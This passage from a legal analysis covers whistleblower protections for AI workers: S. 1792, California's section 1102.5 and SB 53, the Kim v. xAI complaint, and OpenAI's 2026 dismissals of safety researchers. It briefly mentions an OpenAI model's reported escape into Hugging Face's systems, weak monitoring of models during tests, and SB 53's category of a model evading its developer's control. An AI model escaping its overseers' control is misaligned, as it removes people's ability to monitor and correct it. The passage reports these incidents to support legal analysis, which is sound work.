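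Dodd-Frank has the same unexplained "or" in the U.S. Code's *Protection of whistleblowers* (2020). The law firm Covington, in *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018), read it as giving workers at least six years and sometimes ten, so the later limit governs. OSHA's money-laundering rules repeat both limits but don't specify which one governs. Covington's reading is probably better because the ten-year cap would never apply if the earlier limit governed, but three years is still the safer limit for a worker to assume.

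### The bill beside eight existing routes

Most entries for laws that OSHA enforces come from OSHA's summary chart. "Job" means reinstatement, and "damages" means compensation beyond lost pay.

| Law | Time to start | First stop | Causation test | Worker's route to court | Jury | Main remedies | Effect of an arbitration clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 (not law) | Apparently 90 days | Labor Department | Contributing factor; unclear in court | After 180 days | Yes | Job, double back pay, damages | Probably none |
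| Section 11(c) | 30 days | OSHA | But-for | None; only the department can sue | No suit of her own | Job, back pay, damages, punitive damages | Does not bind the department |
| AIR21 | 90 days | OSHA | Contributing factor | Appeal only | No | Job, back pay, damages | OSHA may accept a fair award |
| Nuclear | 180 days | OSHA | Contributing factor | After 365 days | Not mentioned in the act | Job, back pay, damages | OSHA may accept a fair award |
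| Railroad | 180 days | OSHA | Contributing factor | After 210 days | Yes | Job, back pay, damages, up to $250,000 in punitive damages | OSHA may accept a fair award |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 180 days | OSHA | Contributing factor | After 180 days | Yes | Job, back pay, damages | None |
| Dodd-Frank | Safest within three years | Federal court | Probably but-for | Immediate | Not mentioned in the act | Job, double back pay, legal costs | Can block the lawsuit |
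| Anti-money-laundering | 90 days | OSHA | Contributing factor; unclear in court | After 180 days | Yes | Job, double back pay, damages | None |
| Federal contractors | Three years | Inspector general | Contributing factor | After a refusal, or about 210 days | Yes | Job, back pay, damages | May block the lawsuit |

For the tester, what she reports matters more than anything in the table. If her private employer has no federal contracts, none of the eight existing routes protects a truthful warning that its model is dangerous when nobody has broken a law or misled investors. The bill probably would protect that warning. Even with a slow agency and a short deadline, she would be better off than with no claim.

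A worker with a choice of laws might prefer one with a longer filing deadline than the bill's. Suppose a listed AI company dismisses an engineer who reported that it had lied to shareholders about a model's safety, and she spends four months negotiating severance. On day 120 she could still file under Sarbanes-Oxley, but her claim under the bill would have expired a month earlier. She would also have lost the chance of double back pay, unless she had written to the SEC before her dismissal and so could have a Dodd-Frank claim.

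### The burden of proof in court

The bill applies AIR21's burdens of proof to complaints at the Labor Department, but its provisions on lawsuits, which cover the jury and the time limits, don't mention burdens of proof. Congress can close this gap with language like that in the law for public-transit workers. As printed in the U.S. Code, that law provides that a worker's lawsuit "shall be governed by the same legal burdens of proof" as her agency complaint. Sarbanes-Oxley also applies the AIR21 burdens in court.

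An employer could argue that the omission was deliberate and that a worker in court must meet the but-for test, because the bill forbids retaliation "because of" a report. The worker could answer that both routes enforce the same prohibition, and that Congress is unlikely to have wanted her case to become harder to prove because the department was late. The money-laundering law has the same omission, so a court decision under that law could settle the question before anyone sues under the bill.

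The answer would decide close cases like the tester's, since she could win at the Labor Department but lose in court under a but-for test. Until the law is clearer, a worker with mixed evidence would have a good reason to keep her complaint at the agency even after she could ask for a jury.

### Waivers and arbitration

No contract, policy or condition of employment could waive or alter a worker's rights under the bill. Bullock and Arnold think this clearly resolves the problem of confidentiality agreements that purport to forbid reports. It would certainly stop a company from defending a dismissal by citing such an agreement. A company that sued a former employee for breach of contract might still argue that the bill protects her from discrimination at work but not from lawsuits. She could reply that suing her over a protected report is retaliation affecting the terms of her post-employment,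 and the ban on waivers would strengthen that argument.

The ban expressly covers agreements that require arbitration, mediation or a similar process "prior to seeking relief". That phrase is a slightly awkward fit for most employment contracts, which make arbitration a substitute for court rather than a step before it. Sarbanes-Oxley and the money-laundering law add a separate sentence that makes agreements to arbitrate future disputes unenforceable. In *Daly*, the Second Circuit sent a Dodd-Frank claim to arbitration partly because Congress had put such a sentence in similar laws but not in the one governing that claim.

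An employer could use the same reasoning against the bill, but its case would be weaker. The bill mentions arbitration explicitly and guarantees a jury trial that no contract may alter, while Dodd-Frank's retaliation section doesn't mention arbitration. Even Fisher Phillips advised employers that arbitration agreements would not prevent workers from seeking relief. Congress could remove the remaining doubt by copying one more sentence from the money-laundering law.

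It could also copy that law's clause preserving workers' rights under other federal and state laws, which Dodd-Frank has too. Omitting the clause probably would not cancel those rights. But courts in some states refuse a public-policy claim when a statute already provides a remedy, and an employer there could argue that the new federal claim replaces the state one. A worker who missed the 90-day deadline could then have fewer options than she would have had without the bill.

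## 2025 and 2026: California's AI law and claims in state court

Until Congress passes an AI whistleblower law, most AI workers who lose their jobs over a warning will depend on state law. In California, the main statute is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects workers who report suspected violations of any law. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has also protected some safety staff who warn of a catastrophic danger, even if no law has been broken. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued under section 1102.5 in June 2026 over a dismissal that happened before SB 53 took effect.

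### Reports that section 1102.5 protects

Under the text published by FindLaw, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for giving information to a government or law-enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. She is protected even if making the report is part of her job, as it usually is for a safety tester. The listed recipients do not include journalists or outside evaluators.

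The section also applies when an employer believes that someone has made a report or may make one. If a company dismissed a tester because her manager thought she was about to write to the attorney general, she could have a claim even if she had not written. Refusing to take part in an activity is riskier than reporting it, because the section protects a refusal only if the activity "would result in" a violation, so a reasonable but mistaken belief may not be enough.

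Section 1102.5 protects people who work through staffing firms better than the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would. It generally treats a business that gets workers from a staffing firm as an employer, so a data labeler could bring a claim against the AI developer as well as the firm that pays her. The section protects only employees, though, so it does not cover a genuinely self-employed tester.

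The section does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, which could be a problem for workers at AI companies. Suppose an engineer sends a regulator her company's full training method to prove that the company made one false statement to customers. The company could say it dismissed her for disclosing the method. The federal immunity for confidential reports should protect her from a trade-secret lawsuit, but it doesn't stop her employer from dismissing her. She would be safer describing the false statement and telling the regulator which records to request.

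### The Labor Commissioner or the courts

A worker can take a section 1102.5 claim to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces California's employment laws, or go straight to court. *How to file a retaliation/discrimination complaint*, from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, gives most workers one year from the retaliation to file. Section 98.7 of the Labor Code, as printed in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), allows extra time for good cause and requires an investigator to look into the complaint. The worker must fill in and sign the office's form. She can attach copies of her evidence, but they cannot replace the form, according to the office's *Retaliation and Discrimination Complaints*.

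If the Labor Commissioner finds retaliation, the office can issue a citation ordering the employer to stop and to remedy the violation. According to CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, an employer that willfully refuses to reinstate a worker can face a penalty of $100 a day, up to $20,000. That is too little to deter a large AI developer, so the worker may need a court to enforce the order. If the office dismisses a complaint about workplace safety, the worker has 15 days to appeal. For other complaints, she would normally have to sue.

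A worker can sue under section 1102.5 without first filing with an agency, according to a guide by a California employment lawyer (Smith 2026). Courts generally allow three years to sue for damages under the section, but only one year to claim its civil penalty. A claim for dismissal in violation of public policy has a two-year limit. Someone dismissed on 1 May 2026 would have until 1 May 2027 to file with the Labor Commissioner or sue for the penalty, until 1 May 2028 to bring the public-policy claim, and until 1 May 2029 to sue for damages under section 1102.5. An open complaint with the Labor Commissioner might not extend the deadlines for suing.

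A worker who wins in court can recover lost pay and damages for distress, and the judge can make the employer pay her legal fees. She may also get her job and benefits back. The employer can face a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, which goes to her, not to the state. She can recover punitive damages on the public-policy claim if the employer acted with malice. Many AI workers will have to seek these remedies from an arbitrator because their contracts require arbitration.

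### The burden of proof and the 90-day presumption

California adopted its own version of the contributing-factor test in 2003, in section 1102.6 of the Labor Code. As under AIR21, the employer must prove its defense by clear and convincing evidence. Under section 1102.6, that defense must rest on legitimate, independent reasons.

Some courts nevertheless kept using a test that the US Supreme Court had devised in 1973 for discrimination cases. Under that test, once the employer gives a lawful reason for its decision, the worker must prove that reason is a pretext. The California Supreme Court ended this in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), which is unrelated to the Fidelity case of a similar name. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong color so the company would not have to buy it back from a store. He reported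 this, and PPG later fired him, citing poor performance. The court held that section 1102.6 governs these claims, as Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), an employment-law guide for businesses, notes.

The ruling matters when the employer's reason is partly true. Suppose a tester reports that her company is deceiving customers about a model's safety, and the company dismisses her for missing deadlines, which she did miss. Under the 1973 test, she might lose because the missed deadlines were not a pretext. Under section 1102.6, she can concede she missed them and still win, unless the company proves it would have dismissed her for that alone.

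Timing can also help her, because since 1 January 2024 California law has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected acts, though the employer can rebut the presumption. The California Legislature's *CA SB497* put this rule in section 98.6, a broader ban on retaliation than section 1102.5. The National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) lists section 1102.5 among the sections that now contain the presumption, but the current text of that section does not include it.

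Section 98.6 protects conduct covered by the chapter of the Labor Code that begins at section 1101, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*. That chapter includes section 1102.5, so a worker who reports a violation of law has reason to claim under both sections. The presumption is most useful to a worker who has little evidence beyond the dates. If the company acts on the 91st day or later, the worker loses the presumption but can still use the timing as evidence.

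### Who can use SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put its whistleblower rules in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. The rules apply only to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

Only a frontier developer's "covered employees" can use the rules, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and thefts of model weights that cause injury or loss of property. A biosecurity evaluator or an engineer who guards the weights should qualify. A product engineer who comes across the same danger by accident probably would not. The Institute for Law & AI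 described an earlier version of the bill as protecting contractors too, but the final law covers only employees. If a worker's job title is vague, any document that gives her responsibility for these risks is worth keeping because it could help show that she is covered.

SB 53 protects two kinds of report. The first is a report by an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

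The harm must also result from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes harm from information that a user could easily find in a similar form elsewhere, and from lawful activity by the federal government.

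These limits would probably defeat the claim of the safety tester who warned that a model gave working instructions for breaking into a hospital's network. Expert-level help from a model counts only if it involves one of the four kinds of weapon, and in her example a human attacker carries out the break-in. Her claim would be much stronger if the model had broken into a test network by itself and she had explained how the same attack could injure more than 50 patients. An employee who had foreseen the OpenAI model's escape into Hugging Face's systems could point to loss of control, but she too would need a reason to fear harm on that scale.

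The second kind of report concerns a violation of SB 53's own safety rules. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers whose annual revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If the tester's company was that large and had committed in its framework to an outside review before release, she could report that it had skipped the review, and she would not have to predict casualties.

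These duties also extend the reach of section 1102.5, because a violation of SB 53 is a violation of state law. Any employee can therefore report a violation under section 1102.5, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for people who are not covered employees. This may be SB 53's main benefit for most staff at a frontier developer.

### Two employees and one dangerous model

Suppose a large San Francisco developer is about to release a model that can guide a user through making a biological weapon. The company has followed its safety framework and described the risk accurately, so it has broken no law. A biosecurity evaluator tells her supervisor that the safeguards are too weak and that releasing the model could kill hundreds of people. If the company fires her for saying this, SB 53 protects her, but section 1102.5 does not, because she has no violation to report.

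A salesperson at the same company notices a false claim in its brochures that an independent laboratory has checked the model's medical advice. She tells her manager that the company is deceiving customers. Section 1102.5 protects her, but SB 53 does not, because she has no responsibility for critical safety incidents and the false claim is not about catastrophic risk. If she had instead repeated the evaluator's warning about biological weapons, neither law would have protected her.

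| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | All | Frontier developers |
| Workers | Employees, including many from staffing firms | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Protected reports | Suspected violations of any law | Dangers from a catastrophic risk; suspected violations of SB 53 |
| Outside recipients | Any government or law-enforcement agency | The state attorney general or a federal authority |
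| Causation test | Contributing factor | Contributing factor |
| Civil penalty for the worker | Up to $10,000 | None listed |
| Legal fees | At the court's discretion | At the court's discretion |
| Exception for trade secrets | Yes | None stated |

### Where to send an SB 53 report

Under SB 53, a covered employee can write to the state attorney general or a federal authority, or use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The law does not list the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient, although that office receives the developers' own incident reports. An employee who writes only to that office may have no protection under SB 53, though section 1102.5 would apply if she reported a violation of law.

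Inside the company, a covered employee can report an issue to anyone with authority over her, or to another covered employee with authority to deal with it. A company lawyer who has no responsibility for safety incidents might not count as covered, so copying her own manager would be safer.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously. The company must update the person who reported each month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in the report. Employees can use the channel for any report they make in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause. An employee who reports an honest hunch may therefore have no claim if the company identifies and punishes her.

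Frontier developers must tell covered employees about these rights. They can do this by posting a notice at every workplace, giving new staff an equivalent notice and sending one periodically to remote staff. Or they can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure the employee acknowledges it. Workers have good reason to keep this notice, because it suggests the company considered them covered employees.

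Developers may not make or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one therefore could not lawfully prevent such a report, although it might still restrict other criticism.

### Relief under SB 53

SB 53 uses the same burdens of proof as section 1102.6 and lets a court award legal fees to a worker who wins. It doesn't mention back pay, damages for distress or a filing deadline. A worker could presumably seek ordinary damages and would have three years to sue, the limit California sets for most claims created by statute, but no court appears to have ruled on either point. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks the law's publication and reporting rules, but that provision does not list retaliation.

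Under California's AI law, a covered employee can ask a superior court for a temporary injunction, and the court must grant appropriate relief if she shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. The employee could ask to return to work while the case continues. This resembles OSHA's preliminary reinstatement, except that she goes directly to a judge. Section 1102.62 of the Labor Code already offered a similar procedure to workers with section 1102.5 claims.

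Whether the 90-day presumption applies is less clear. SB 53's sections are in a separate chapter, 5.1, which is not named in section 98.6's passage on protected conduct. However, *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, describes section 98.6 as also protecting workers who exercise rights under the Labor Code. A worker could argue that making an SB 53 report is one of those rights.

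There are no official figures yet on how often employees use SB 53. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual report on the disclosures the office has reviewed. The disclosures themselves are exempt from California's public-records law.

### Kim v. xAI and SpaceX

Kim filed his case in Santa Clara County Superior Court on 9 June 2026, days before SpaceX's shares began trading. He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The account below comes from the *Complaint* (2026) by his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, and no court has tested its allegations.

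Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built the software it used to collect training data for its chatbot, Grok. After a promotion that December, he reported to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. He says he told Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that the company was putting too few resources into safety. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. Ba allegedly replied to such concerns that "AI safety is useless" and, another time, that "AI will kill us all anyway."

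In June 2025 Kim and Hendrycks began studying whether Grok treated racial groups differently. The next month Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and Kim moved to the safety team full-time. He says he confirmed that the model systematically discriminated against some groups, and that in August he sent a written report to the legal department. Ba received a copy. On Friday 12 September, Kim updated Elon Musk, xAI's founder, on the project.

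Ba dismissed Kim the following Monday, in the week Kim and Hendrycks had planned to demonstrate their findings. According to the complaint, Ba said the safety project was "not working out". Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that the dismissal had no basis. Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba had kept changing his explanation. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and got no reply.

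He makes five claims:

| Claim | What it could add |
|---|---|
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | The contributing-factor test, damages and legal fees |
| Labor Code section 98.6 | The presumption for punishment within 90 days |
| Dismissal in violation of public policy | Punitive damages |
| Unfair Competition Law | Mainly restitution, meaning the return of money owed to him |
| Breach of the duty of good faith in his contract | Compensation for shares he says xAI dismissed him partly to avoid granting |

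The timing helps Kim's case. xAI dismissed him three days after he briefed Musk and within 90 days of everything he reported from July onward, so the presumption could apply if those reports qualify. Ba knew about the safety work directly, so xAI's knowledge should be easy to prove. Hendrycks could be an important witness, but xAI may portray him as Kim's ally because the two were working on the same project.

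Kim will have a harder time connecting his warnings to violations of law. The complaint cites a federal ban on distributing instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction. To violate that ban, the distributor must know that the recipient intends to use them for a violent crime, which would be difficult to show for a chatbot that answers strangers. The complaint also quotes a California provision under which AI "should" not discriminate. That reads more like a statement of policy than a binding rule for companies, so it may help his public-policy claim more than his claim under section 1102.5.

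The consumer-protection theory looks stronger. Kim says he believed that xAI was misrepresenting Grok to customers as safe, unbiased and accurate. He has to prove only that he had reasonable cause to believe this and reported information that showed it, not that xAI actually misrepresented Grok. xAI could answer that he was proposing better tests and training, as a safety engineer would, and never reported deception. The August report may decide this point, because he sent it to the company's lawyers and it presumably survives.

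SB 53 cannot help Kim because Governor Gavin Newsom signed it two weeks after the dismissal, and it took effect more than three months later. If the same events had happened in 2026, Kim would probably have been a covered employee from July, when he joined the safety team. His warnings about biological weapons could have qualified for protection even without a violation of law. His findings on racial bias would not have qualified, nor would his warnings about ordinary bombs, since conventional explosives are not among the four kinds of weapon the law covers.

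He might still have a claim under the defense-contractor law, if xAI's Pentagon award of July 2025 made the company a contractor. He has until September 2028 to file, though the inspector general could reject the claim because of his state lawsuit.

SpaceX is a defendant because it bought xAI in February 2026 and, according to the complaint, took on its liabilities. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to questions about the lawsuit. Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026) reports that Kim repeated his account to the New York City Council on 16 October. A SpaceX government-relations manager told the hearing that she did not know about the dismissal. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said afterwards that she believed the manager was lying. The exchange has little bearing on the case, which depends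 on why Ba acted.

As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on Kim's claims, and neither company appears to have explained its defense publicly. Any formal answer should be in the court's records under case number 26CV495445.

### New York's broader danger rule

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects many of the people SB 53 leaves out. It covers former employees and individual contractors. Its danger standard sets no minimum number of casualties, so the hospital-hacking warning would have a good chance of qualifying if the tester worked in Manhattan. She would have two years to sue and could ask for a jury, reinstatement, back pay, a penalty of up to $10,000 and, for willful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages. Before going to a public body, she would generally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor, with exceptions such as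 imminent danger. Section 740 also lacks California's contributing-factor test, so a case with mixed evidence may be harder to win under it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The act does not appear to have its own retaliation provisions, so an employee who reports a breach would rely on section 740.

### Whether federal law displaces these protections

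No federal statute currently appears to override California's or New York's whistleblower rules. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only an act of Congress or a court ruling could displace these protections, so a worker may want to check for either before filing.

Federal law is more likely to preempt, or override, SB 53 than section 1102.5. SB 53 applies specifically to AI developers, and by its own terms it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The contract exception could matter for classified work. Section 1102.5 applies to every employer in the state, so a federal law aimed at state AI regulation would be less likely to reach it. Such a law could still narrow section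 1102.5 indirectly. If Congress canceled SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework, an employee who reported a breach of the framework might no longer be reporting a violation of law.

A new federal retaliation law would not necessarily bar state claims either. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), a laboratory technician at a nuclear-fuel plant sued under state law for emotional distress, saying the company had punished her for reporting radioactive contamination. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected General Electric's argument that the federal nuclear whistleblower law, which had its own complaint procedure, barred her claim. California workers could cite that decision if the AI Whistleblower Protection Act passed without a clause preserving state rights.

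## 2026: dismissals at OpenAI and competing proposals in Congress

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, less than a month after SB 53 took effect. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she lost her job within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies.

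If a law with a contributing-factor test covered her objections, the short time between them and her dismissal would help her show that they played a part. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination allegation alone. Its evidence would be strong if the male employee had complained in writing before she objected, and much weaker if the allegation surfaced only after she had opposed the launch.

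Her harder problem may be finding a law that covers what she reported. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks and violations of the act itself, and a product that harms children one at a time probably would not count as a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would cover her only if she had reasonable cause to believe she was reporting a violation of law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, with its danger clause, might have suited her better, but it had not become law.

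### The Great American AI Act

In June, members of Congress put forward two more proposals. One was a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, dated 2 June, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It combines rules for frontier developers with provisions on jobs, cybersecurity and research. Its whistleblower protections are in section 113.

Much of section 113 matches S. 1792, including the complaint to the Labor Department, the move to a jury trial after 180 days, double back pay and the ban on waivers. The draft also leaves the same doubts about the filing deadline and the burden of proof in court.

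The proposals differ mainly in what a worker can report. The draft from Rep. Obernolte's office defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law or regulations related to developing, deploying or operating AI. That definition does not include a failure to respond to a danger, and the draft has no separate category for security lapses that could let someone steal a model.

The draft may still protect some warnings of danger, because it also covers "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the civil-service law. One of those paragraphs protects federal employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A private employer could argue that its staff can't make a disclosure "under" a law for federal employees. The worker could answer that section 113 is about people who work for businesses, so the reference would have almost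 no effect if it excluded them. The worker's reading seems better, but S. 1792 would make this argument unnecessary. That bill also covers dangers to national security, which the civil-service paragraph does not mention.

The draft would also create new federal duties, giving employees more violations to report. Frontier developers would have to tell federal regulators about safety incidents and could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The largest would also need audits by licensed outside organizations. An employee who revealed that her company had hidden an incident or misstated an auditor's findings to the government could therefore point to a breach of federal law.

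Those auditors are not on the draft's list of people a worker can safely report to. An auditor who finds that a developer's noncompliance poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Attorney General within seven days. To be protected, an employee who gave the auditor the crucial fact would have to argue that the auditor was "another individual working for the employer" with authority to investigate misconduct. The company could reply that the draft requires auditors to be independent. Adding auditors to the list would settle whether such reports are protected.

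| | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of federal law on AI | Covered | Covered |
| Danger when nobody has broken a law | Covered expressly | Covered only through the civil-service reference |
| Security lapses that expose a model to theft | Covered expressly | Covered only if they breach federal law or meet the danger test |
| New safety duties for developers | None | Incident reports, published safety frameworks and audits |
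| First stop for a retaliation complaint | Labor Department | Labor Department |
| Effect on state AI laws | No express override | Overrides laws specifically on model development for three years |

The proposal in the last row could remove protection that some Californians have now. Tech Policy Press expects it to override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It exempts laws of general application and common-law remedies, so section 1102.5 and the public-policy claim should survive. Workers could argue that SB 53's retaliation sections also survive, because they regulate employment and not model development. If a court disagreed, a biosecurity evaluator who warned of a lawful but dangerous release would have to rely on the civil-service reference.

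Whistleblower groups opposed federal preemption before the draft appeared. In a December 2025 letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) argued that preemption would eliminate safety standards that states had created while Congress had not acted. This matters for retaliation claims because a worker can't report a breach of a standard that no longer exists. The objection is weaker against the draft, which would replace state duties with federal ones. The draft's preemption and audit requirement would both expire after three years, while section 113 has no expiry date.

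### The defense-bill amendment

On 24 June, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons submitted similar protections as SA 6115, an amendment to S. 4784, the Senate's annual defense bill. Congress passes a defense bill almost every year, so attaching a proposal to it can be quicker than waiting for a separate vote. But the *Congressional Record* lists more than 200 amendments to the bill that day. The Senate ordered SA 6115 "to lie on the table", meaning that it had neither adopted nor rejected the amendment and could consider it later.

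Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment nearly identical to S. 1792. They also say it extends protection to contractors and provides meaningful remedies, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors and offers double back pay, so the practical difference between the two may be small.

SA 6115 can become law only if its language is in the final defense bill. House and Senate negotiators usually agree on a compromise text in December, and they can add or drop provisions without a separate floor vote on each. The June record shows that the senators submitted the amendment, and in August Sayidali and colleagues still described it as a proposal that might reach a vote. Neither source shows whether the negotiators included it, so a worker would need to check the final text before treating it as more than a proposal.

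The quickest check is to search that text for "AI violation", the term that S. 1792 and the House draft both use. The negotiators' explanatory statement may be less helpful because it may omit an amendment that neither chamber adopted. Even if the text includes the language, the president must still sign the bill, and a new retaliation law would probably not cover earlier dismissals unless Congress specified that it did.

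### The October dispute

After disclosing the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had access to OpenAI for six days. Nolan also reports that critics thought METR had too little time and access. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, says he was the company's technical contact for the investigation.

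Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It told the Wall Street Journal that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company wrote on X on 9 October that it had acted after "a thorough investigation". It called the matter a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

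The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says the company told him, without giving details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

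OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a congressional letter. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary conversations, though the setting could look like concealment. It may also have erased messages that would show which side is right.

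These October reports mention no retaliation complaint by any of the three, and Sayidali and colleagues mention none by the executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January. Workers can file with an agency without announcing it, so unreported complaints may exist.

### Why the recipient matters

According to OpenAI, the researchers gave confidential details to an outside safety organization. Neither S. 1792 nor SB 53 lists private evaluators as recipients, so such a disclosure probably would not be protected under either, even if the details revealed a serious danger.

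Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who reached a similar conclusion about existing law. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside AI safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not have enough information to say whether OpenAI was right to fire the researchers.

The researchers' version makes the dismissals look less fair, but it doesn't by itself give them a retaliation claim. If Korbak was doing his job and shared nothing confidential, OpenAI may have dismissed him over something he didn't do, which at-will employment generally allows. He would still need to have made a protected report, such as a warning to his manager that the company was not monitoring a dangerous model. If he had, a false explanation for his dismissal could be good evidence that OpenAI dismissed him because of the warning. The letter that the three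 published on 8 October cannot be that report because OpenAI had already dismissed them.

If S. 1792 were law, Korbak could also argue that it protected his report to METR. The bill covers reports to someone working for the employer who he reasonably believed had authority to investigate misconduct, and OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board has accepted reports to external auditors under Sarbanes-Oxley for a similar reason. OpenAI could respond that METR is independent and was not working for it. The argument fails under SB 53, which limits internal recipients to people with authority over the employee and other covered employees with authority to address the problem.

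This table assumes that the worker is within each law's scope and that the content of her report qualifies:

| Recipient | S. 1792 (not law) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own manager | Protected | Protected |
| California attorney general | Protected | Protected |
| Federal Trade Commission | Protected | Protected |
| Member of Congress | Protected | Unclear, since the law refers to a "federal authority" |
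| METR, while investigating at OpenAI's request | Arguable | Not protected |
| Redwood researcher in a private chat | Probably not protected | Not protected |
| Journalist | Not protected | Not protected |

Two of the government offices in the table were already looking into OpenAI when the dismissals became public. Nolan reports that California's attorney general had just issued the company an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents, and that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into AI safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher who took a qualifying concern to either office would have had a much stronger claim under SB 53 than one who took it to Redwood.

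### The letter from House Democrats

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, began questioning OpenAI about its cybersecurity incidents on 10 August. The company replied on 31 August. In a follow-up letter, Casar called the response insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted (Office of Representative Greg Casar, 2026).

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote again about the dismissals. They asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a firing offense. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

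In the letter, the lawmakers also cite a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's August response had not mentioned this.

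OpenAI had until 13 November to answer the letter's 11 sets of questions. Casar's website hosts his correspondence with the company, so any reply may appear there. Congress cannot reinstate the researchers by letter, but a written answer could help them in a later case if OpenAI changed its explanation.

### Labor Department first or court first

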